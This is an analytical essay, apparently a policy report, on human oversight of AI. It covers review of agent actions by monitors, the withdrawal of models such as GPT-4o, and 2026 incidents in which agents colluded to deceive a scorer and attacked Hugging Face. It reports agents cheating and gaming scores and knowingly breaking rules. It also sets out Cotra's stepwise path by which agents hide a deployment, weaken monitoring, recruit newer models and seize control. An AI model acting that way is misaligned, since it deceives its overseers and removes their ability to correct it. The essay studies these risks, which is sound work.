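Armed forces have argued about human approval for longer. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also exempts some defences against sudden or massed attacks from its special review by senior officials, because incoming missiles may leave no time for a decision.

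A person can also approve every strike and still decide very little. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target recommended by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they sometimes approved targets without enough time to assess them.

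Unlike a missile, a coding agent can nearly always wait for human approval. The pressure to work quickly in software comes from cost and competition, and a company or a law could reduce it.

### Supervision by exception

Nobody running thousands of agents can approve every action, and people who trust human oversight do not usually ask for that. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's view that requiring approval for each action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view. In *supervision by exception*, software handles routine cases and sends people the few that need judgement, much as bank staff review only the payments their software flags as suspicious.

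The approach works best if people can pick out the decisions that matter. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need approval for about eight, and someone could spend several minutes on each. But Claude classified each action separately, and OpenAI's long-running model showed that a series of harmless-looking steps can have an irreversible result.

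Anthropic's figures for its own agents show how little of agents' work can reach a human reviewer. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. One monitor checked every action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 over the month. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human. Business Today reports that the second monitor flagged one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people saw roughly one in every one to two million.

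The 50 transcripts that reach reviewers each week may be all those that needed a person, or only as many as the reviewers had time for. Anthropic could find out by giving reviewers another 50 flagged transcripts, chosen at random from those the software did not send on, without telling them which were which. If the reviewers would have intervened in one of these, a rough estimate for the whole week would be 2,000 missed cases (100,000 × 1/50). One case is too few for a reliable rate, so the company would have to repeat this for several months. The test would not cover transcripts that the monitor never flagged. Checking those requires the planted cases and random audits used to measure detection.

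Reviewers' decisions need testing too. A company could record how often reviewers overrule an agent, how long they take to decide, and whether the agent had already finished by the time they did. It could also include some cases with a known right answer, as Anthropic did with its testers. Overruling 3% of serious cases might be correct, but it would be worrying if reviewers should have overruled 30%.

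The trend would matter more than any single month. If the number of agents doubles and people still catch the same share of planted cases, and agents obey their refusals, supervision by exception is keeping up, and those who fear a gradual handover should lower their estimate of H. If the agents' work grows tenfold but the number of cases that reach people stays at 50, and reviewers catch a shrinking share of the planted ones, the veto point is disappearing even though the company's rules still require it.

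## Withdrawing an AI model that people depend on

Withdrawing a model stops everything it does, whereas refusing an agent's request stops only one action. Withdrawal is also the most disruptive refusal, because everyone who uses the model loses it at once. If people depend on a model so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than anyone will accept, they have lost this veto point even though the switch still works. Three recent cases show how close people have come to that: OpenAI's attempts to remove GPT-4o, the US government's order against two Anthropic models, and the spread of Chinese open-weight models through American companies.

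### GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people. Users complained that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and had finished by 30 April. It promised that signs of such behaviour could block future launches, even when users seemed to like the new model.

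This withdrawal was easy because the update was only three days old and OpenAI had the previous version ready to replace it.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's way of talking. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that style as people-pleasing and reports that some users had become attached to the model. They probably missed a milder form of the trait that OpenAI had rolled back in April.

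OpenAI tried again in 2026. On 29 January it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and on 13 February it did. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on any given day, and OpenAI considered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 good enough to replace it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company also kept adjusting the tone of its newer models in response to complaints.

The 0.1% figure understates the remaining attachment. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, so most users could not choose it. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is also 100,000 people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some who tried to build their own replacement. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it running for software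 developers.

OpenAI's August reversal shows that a vocal minority of customers can make a company restore a model within a day. But OpenAI was replacing an old product with a new one and lost little by keeping both, so the same pressure might not have worked if the model had been dangerous.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

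Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, although it thought the order was a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness.

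The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to older and less capable models. Several found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could write the same code.

The Commerce Department used its power over exports. It can send a company a private "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to specific customers in China, but that a ban covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends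 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds:

- a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that requires a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds depend on counting the use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions since 2009, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the administration had also dropped a rule in May 2025 that would have created an export category for model weights. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law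 did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that review probably made the order faster, but it also removed a chance for someone to notice that older models could do the same things.

### Who lost access, and why the models came back

Most users could keep working because Anthropic's other models remained available. New sessions moved to Claude Opus 4.8 or another model the user had chosen, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and other companies' software that requested Fable by name stopped working.

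Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders had already asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu, offered its own model instead. In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, warns that a business can lose whole processes it has redesigned around a model.

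On 26 June the government let a list of trusted partners, including organisations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in return the company trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about misuse. The filter blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so users have not regained all the access they lost.

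Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, sees the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered similar abilities. This is plausible, but the government also got the fix and the cooperation it wanted. A senior White House official had called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The public record does not show how much the customers' complaints mattered.

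The episode is good evidence that a government can have a leading model switched off within hours, at least if the company obeys. It is a poor test of whether a government can withdraw a model that people depend on, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few businesses could have reorganised their work around it in that time, and its users still had the models they had used the week before. An order to withdraw every Claude model would have been a much harder test.

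Anthropic's defence also raises a problem with withdrawing a single model. If other models could do the same thing, removing Fable 5 achieved little. Removing all of them would have achieved more, but would also have taken away the substitutes that made the shutdown bearable. The same choice would arise if many companies' models shared a dangerous tendency.

### Refusing a model before anyone depends on it

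A government can avoid much of this disruption by acting before release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a wider release. OpenAI lost about 12 days of sales, but no customer had to rebuild anything.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that these events started a licensing system. He says no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. A presidential order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for advanced models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the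 government had still not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

This power could raise S, the chance that people stop an attempt they have detected, if officials use it well, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model to help a competitor, or give one political party early access. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power with public disclosure and court review.

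A veto before release also protects only against dangers that testers can find by then. Some of the misbehaviour in the 2026 incidents appeared only after agents had worked together for days, so people would still need to be able to withdraw a model after release.

### Models nobody can recall

The June order worked because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled all public access to the two models. The maker of an open-weight model lacks that control, and a government order to stop distributing the model would not affect copies already downloaded.

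On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They found that such models were already common across the economy and that much of their use was hard to track. They attribute the models' wide use to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models.

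Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August, 60% of American use of OpenRouter, a service that passes work to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and leaves out companies that run the models on their own computers. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

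Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If each conversation took a person ten minutes, Airbnb would need about 1,700 extra eight-hour shifts a day to do without AI altogether. But it could switch to an American model, so in practice it would face a larger bill and some retraining. The delivery company DoorDash also uses Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer for the models, so there was no contract to cancel.

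The chairmen warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this on experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. In 2012 a House committee called their equipment a direct threat to American networks, but small and rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it.

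The comparison explains how dependence grows better than it explains how long removal would take. Replacing network equipment means sending people to thousands of masts, while a programmer can sometimes switch models by editing a line of code. The slow part is likely to be retraining and retesting a customised model, and finding every place a company uses it. Uren also finds the report vague about what harm the models might do.

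The third company, Anysphere, could show how long it takes to stop using a model. It makes the programming tool Cursor and built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, so it has a ready substitute. If the change still took years, the chairmen's warning would be much more convincing.

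Getting businesses to stop using a model is also much easier than getting rid of every copy. Suppose 10,000 organisations each have one copy, and a ban persuades 99% of them to delete it. That would end most commercial dependence, but 100 copies would remain. Those might be enough for an AI able to take control, and their owners could make more.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that governments can still act at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one, since the largest models need data-centre chips and cloud companies can refuse to run these models. Restricting computing power would be less useful against small models, which Anthropic's researchers have run on cheap television boxes.

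### What decides whether a withdrawal works

| Attempt | Who held the switch | What users had instead | Who bore most of the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | The previous version | Almost nobody | Complete within five days |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Subscribers who preferred GPT-4o | Reversed within 24 hours |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | The few who still used it | Gone from ChatGPT, still open to developers |
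| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, under government orders | Older Claude models and competitors | Customers and Anthropic | Off within hours, back after 19 days |
| Chinese open-weight models | Everyone with a copy | American models, often dearer | Companies that use them | Nobody can recall them |

The number of users alone is a poor guide to how soon a model's withdrawal will be reversed. A minority of subscribers got OpenAI to reverse its decision in a day, while the much larger public that lost Fable 5 waited almost three weeks. OpenAI depended on its subscribers for income, but the Commerce Department did not depend on Anthropic's customers. An authority that loses nothing by withdrawing a model can act quickly, but it has less reason to check that the danger is real. A company knows more about the model but has a financial reason not to withdraw it.

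Having a good substitute matters at least as much. Suppose that 10 million people each save an hour a day with a model and would save 55 minutes with the next best one. If the model were withdrawn, they would lose a total of about 830,000 hours a day. Without a substitute, they would lose 10 million hours a day, or 12 times as much. Businesses that keep a second supplier, as Agrawal recommends, therefore protect themselves and also make a shutdown easier. But a second supplier doesn't help if its model has the same fault.

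The model did not resist in any of these cases. The obstacles were customers, competitors and the lack of a central switch, so the cases are evidence about S and H, the chance of a handover without an attempt, but not about T, the chance that a system tries to take control. Users may defend a model whether or not it wants to stay in service, as GPT-4o's users did. A model that did want to stay would start with such supporters, and the petition experiments suggest that people who already agree are the easiest to mobilise.

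### Signs that the veto is being lost

The clearest sign would be someone attempting a justified withdrawal and abandoning it because too many people depended on the model. No case so far fits that description. OpenAI abandoned the August 2025 removal because of its users, but it had no safety reason for removing the model. The government had a disputed safety reason in June 2026, and it gave way only after Anthropic had made changes. Nobody has attempted to recall an open-weight model.

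To recognise such a case, outsiders would need to know why a company or government wanted to withdraw the model and what would have to change before it came back. If officials write down those conditions at the start and later restore the model without meeting them, dependence is a likely explanation. If they restore it only after the conditions are met, the veto worked. The June order had no public conditions, which is one reason its end is so hard to interpret.

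Exceptions could weaken a withdrawal without ending it. In June, organisations that defend critical infrastructure were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. That made sense if the danger came from hackers, because defenders needed the tool, but those organisations would have been some of the worst places to run the model if the danger had come from the model itself. Hospitals, banks and armed forces would have the strongest case for an exception in a real emergency, so it would be worrying if the list of users that nobody is willing to cut off grew each year.

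The most serious failures to withdraw a model might never become public, because people who expect a shutdown to be ruinous may not attempt one. An organisation such as a hospital or bank could look for this problem by switching off its main model for a day each year, without warning most of its staff, and measuring the share of its work left undone. If that share rose from 2% in the first year to 30% in the third, the organisation would be losing its ability to withdraw the model, even if it had never needed to.

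Dependence could greatly increase the overall risk. If it led people to abandon half of the shutdowns they would otherwise have completed, S in the earlier illustrative example would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. The risk from a single attempt would then rise from 4.6% to about 14%, even though the AI was no more capable and no more likely to try.

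## Two readings of the same evidence

People who have closely studied the 2026 incidents agree about most of the facts but disagree about what follows from them. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thinks the attack took the world much of the way to an AI takeover. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that OpenAI neglected known precautions and that better ones could keep more capable agents under control.

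### From a hidden deployment to control of a company

Cotra gave her personal view in August, just after the investigators published their findings. Six months earlier, cheating had typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days to deceive a scorer. She wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

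Readers asked what she meant, and on 30 August she expanded the passage. The 50% is not a probability. It describes how far agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. Another jump of that size, she thinks, could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. Control of the company could then follow in steps:

1. Agents set up a hidden deployment that lasts.
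2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might expose it.
3. They draw newer, more capable models into the group and try to make sure those models share its aims.
4. The newer models protect and expand the deployment while the company hands them more of its work.
5. The group controls the company's operations and the development of future AI.
6. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on these systems, so the group can seize hard power.

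Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first step. She expects agents to be able to set up such a deployment by about the end of February 2027, but this is not a forecast of a takeover by then.

If each of the six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole path would succeed about 26% of the time. At 50% a step, it would succeed less than 2% of the time. The steps aren't independent, because disabling the monitoring would make every later step easier. Different groups could also try repeatedly. But the calculation shows why "halfway" is hard to interpret when nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps are.

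Steps 4 and 6 also require people to cooperate unknowingly, by giving the systems more work and authority. Cotra's path is therefore a takeover attempt that relies on a gradual handover, and people could interrupt it at any veto points that still worked.

Ajeya Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have hidden from people if they had been as interested in human investigators as in the scorer. This is plausible but untested, and only a few months earlier METR had found that agents were poor at stealth. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get", because later groups of agents may be better at hiding what they did.

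### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT possible. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gave the Hinton Lectures, in Toronto in November 2026, as an individual. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and people would make it safe, so his alarm is a change of view.

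Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

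On this account, the July attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. Christiano says it lacked two escalations, since the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. These are large differences, because they are most of what separates misbehaviour from an attempt to gain control. He in effect replies that both could develop from pursuing a score, if people are likely to correct the score once they discover the cheating.

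The blogger Zvi spells out that reasoning in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If a task is hard enough, an agent's best option may be to take over the grading. If people would object, it may do better to quietly compromise the whole company and then protect that position against everyone else. Zvi suspects that many people do not believe an incident could escalate like this, and he calls this a key crux. He also lists milder endings, in which the AI might lose interest once it had its reward, or judge the plan too risky, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

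The July evidence weakens the first of those hopes because the agents kept going after they had the flags, out of concern about how they would be scored. A system that always remains uncertain whether its reward is secure may never have a reason to stop.

Christiano expects future AI systems to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, using drones and robots, and inventing weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* reports his projection that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster.

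He gives several reasons why switching them off would be hard. Enough people would have to agree to do it, and the AI might disrupt their efforts to coordinate. Anyone who stopped using AI would fall behind rivals who continued. A company that paused a dangerous model could lose it to thieves, who would run it with less care. The withdrawals attempted so far have not tested these obstacles, because no model resisted and nobody stole one.

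Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the risk will be much lower than that, but still calls it exceptionally high with realistic policies, and says that no quantitative model supports any particular number. On the podcast he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved as fast as possible. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) would arrive within a year without a slowdown.

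If losing control requires superintelligence, Christiano's figures of a risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that people would lose control in more than 30% of the cases in which superintelligence arrives. With the earlier illustrative values for detection and response, D = S = 0.9, the rate would be only 19% even if every system made one attempt. Christiano must therefore expect weaker defences, repeated attempts or a handover. He does say that companies' risk assessments would probably not detect the danger in time.

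According to *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton said in August that cyberattackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. That describes breaking in well, but staying hidden is closer to the reverse, because a single noticed action can expose a rogue deployment.

### Control over power

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They want people to limit AI's power, meaning its ability to modify its environment.

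In May 2026 they applied this to government policy. Their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- it acts on harms that people anticipate but have not demonstrated;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal processes of government.

The June order against Anthropic came a few weeks later and had all three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions of this kind depend on a single chokepoint and gain only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. They would rather build resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, programs that search software for weaknesses have been far better than unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. These programs mostly strengthened defence, because defenders had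 them too and had better access to their own systems.

That essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, but nobody directed the July agents to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed cases like July's in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology on 14 September. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model, from control, which limits what the model can do whatever its aims. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but will not remain adequate unless companies and researchers invest much more in them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

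They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. These concessions matter because their original case relied on ordinary caution.

They think the evidence also supports another part of their view, the *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless, so people have time to respond. The July agents were bad at hiding their traces, did little serious damage, and provoked a fierce public reaction. Cotra accepts all of this but fears the next group will be better at hiding.

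### Negligence, accident or hype

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, says that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the incident. In her view, talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that the Senate subcommittee, federal regulators and state attorneys general now investigating the attack could give OpenAI a defence if they concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect managers' decisions.

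Khlaaf's claim about prevention is well supported, since OpenAI had a working monitor and did not run it on these tests. But the claim concerns D and S, and provides little evidence about T. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, they would have harmed nobody, and people would know less about what such agents do when they find a way out. Her doubts about intent matter less here than they seem to, because T concerns only how agents act. Platformer sensibly replies that companies can be responsible for their models and still fail to control them fully.

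Some critics have claimed more than the evidence supports. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan in early August that the agents did not know they were cheating. Investigators had not yet published transcripts in which agents wrote that they had no authorisation to attack Hugging Face. In late October, after the transcripts were published, Higgins (2026) had less excuse for writing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents were following a logical path rather than cheating or hacking. The agents were poorly restricted, but they also knew they were breaking the rules.

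The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack with the Morris worm. In 1988 a student released a program meant to measure the early internet, and a bug made it disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The accident led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers, but a wider international network took until about 2005 to develop. The commentary treats such accidents as valuable lessons, but warns that there won't be two decades to respond this time.

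The term "normal accident" comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that even flawless management cannot prevent unexpected failures in some complex systems. This contradicts Khlaaf's view that competent management would have been enough. Perrow concluded that society might need to redesign such technologies or abandon them.

Law professor Kate Klonick raised the problem of hype in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), eight days after OpenAI admitted its role. She uses Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for warnings that accept an industry's biggest claims and so advertise its products. She fears that lawmakers who believe AI is unstoppable will choose the wrong remedy. A bill introduced the day after OpenAI's disclosure would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick would start with mandatory incident reports, independent audits of test environments,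 and liability for harm to outsiders.

Her list would be useful whichever reading is right. The objection that the evidence is hype has become less persuasive since July, because Hugging Face's own records confirm the attack and many of the later disclosures made OpenAI look careless. Motives are a weak guide in any case, since all of these writers may have an interest: Christiano is on the board of OpenAI's foundation, Cotra works for an organisation that studies loss of control, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book.

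### Whether early attempts predict the decisive one

Karnofsky and Carlsmith warned that a capable system might hold back until it could take control, so the attempts people see may be a poor guide to one that could succeed. A year with no detected misbehavior could mean that agents have stopped misbehaving or have become good at hiding it.

This is a fair warning, but it can turn into a theory that fits everything. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a model is *waiting*, meaning that it would try to take control as soon as it could win. Suppose also that a waiting model has a 95% chance of a clean record while it is still weak, and any other model has a 99% chance. After a clean record, the chance that the model is waiting is

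0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 19.3%.

After a lapse, it is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 55.6%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% estimate that an AI able to take control would do so. Under the rule that the 2023 forecasting experiment used, their estimates after a lapse and after a clean record must average to 20% when weighted by the probability of each result. A clean record lowers the estimate only slightly, as the pessimists maintain, but it must lower it if a lapse would raise it. Someone who would become more worried after either result has broken the rule.

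The opposite mistake is to start with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because updating multiplies the starting probability. In November, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira asked the podcaster Prakash Narayanan (not the Princeton professor) whether an incident far more shocking than the July attack could change his mind. Narayanan replied that he expected much crazier events and still ruled out the death of all humans by 2050.

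The July agents look much more like the score-seeking models Christiano describes than like models waiting for a chance to take control. They cheated openly and left traces everywhere, which a waiting model would avoid. Early evidence is also more informative on Christiano's account, because the same tendency should appear in small tasks and large ones. If score-seeking is the danger, he should lower his estimate substantially once models stop cheating on impossible tasks, even when they see no sign of a test. He could reply that the models had learned to hide the tendency, but he would then need some evidence of that.

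Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect research to settle the matter, compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI is more like nuclear war, the risk of which depends on future events that nobody can measure now. Each comparison fits part of the problem. Researchers can investigate, with difficulty, how a particular model behaves when it has an opportunity to take control, but whether companies will monitor it and governments will act depends on choices that people have not yet made.

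Faster progress could make early evidence useless for predicting later evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that arguments about what AI cannot do will then stop applying. But in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that AI's large effects will take decades because many bottlenecks lie between a new ability and its consequences. People need enough time to respond to a warning before a disaster, so small incidents would be a good defence if change took decades, but a poor one over the six to 18 months that worry Christiano.

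### Findings that should move each side

| Reading | Finding it predicted | Finding that should trouble it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack went much of the way to a takeover | Agents trained to score well broke into systems when honest work failed | No known agent has sought lasting control in real work | Several stronger generations of models show no growth in ambition or deception |
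| People can keep control with known methods, if they invest in them | Misbehaviour became public while agents were clumsy and did little harm | OpenAI had a suitable monitor and left it off | Companies do not change, or agents defeat controls that companies applied properly |

Cotra has a good claim to the first prediction. Years before the attack, she argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that the most straightforward way to train very capable AI, using human feedback on many kinds of task, would probably lead to a takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. The cheating fits that argument, but the takeover is still a prediction.

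Her six-month forecast provides an early check. If evaluators find in March 2027 that agents still cannot keep a deployment hidden from an active investigation, she should expect the later steps to take longer too. If they find that agents can, that would mostly be evidence about A. Her four dimensions are a better measure of T, provided testers give each new model similar opportunities and safeguards.

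Christiano's short timescale depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the evidence for that is mixed. He relies on findings by METR and Anthropic that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. In *The newsletter at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their own August study of two cases, which found that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Both findings could be true as long as people still choose the research problems. If an agent chose good problems and solved them without help, Narayanan and Kapoor should shorten their timescale of decades, and if agents repeatedly failed to do this over the next year, Christiano should lengthen his.

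Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether the public reaction will lead to meaningful changes in how companies behave, and they accept the answer as a test of their framework. The new monitoring and outside assessors support their framework so far, but the AI Security Institute's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor is evidence against their cautious optimism that control can keep pace.

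They could still blame another attack on a failure to invest if the company had left its monitors off. They would find it much harder to explain a successful attack on a company that had isolated its agents, limited their permissions and monitored everything they did, and Khlaaf would find it harder still.
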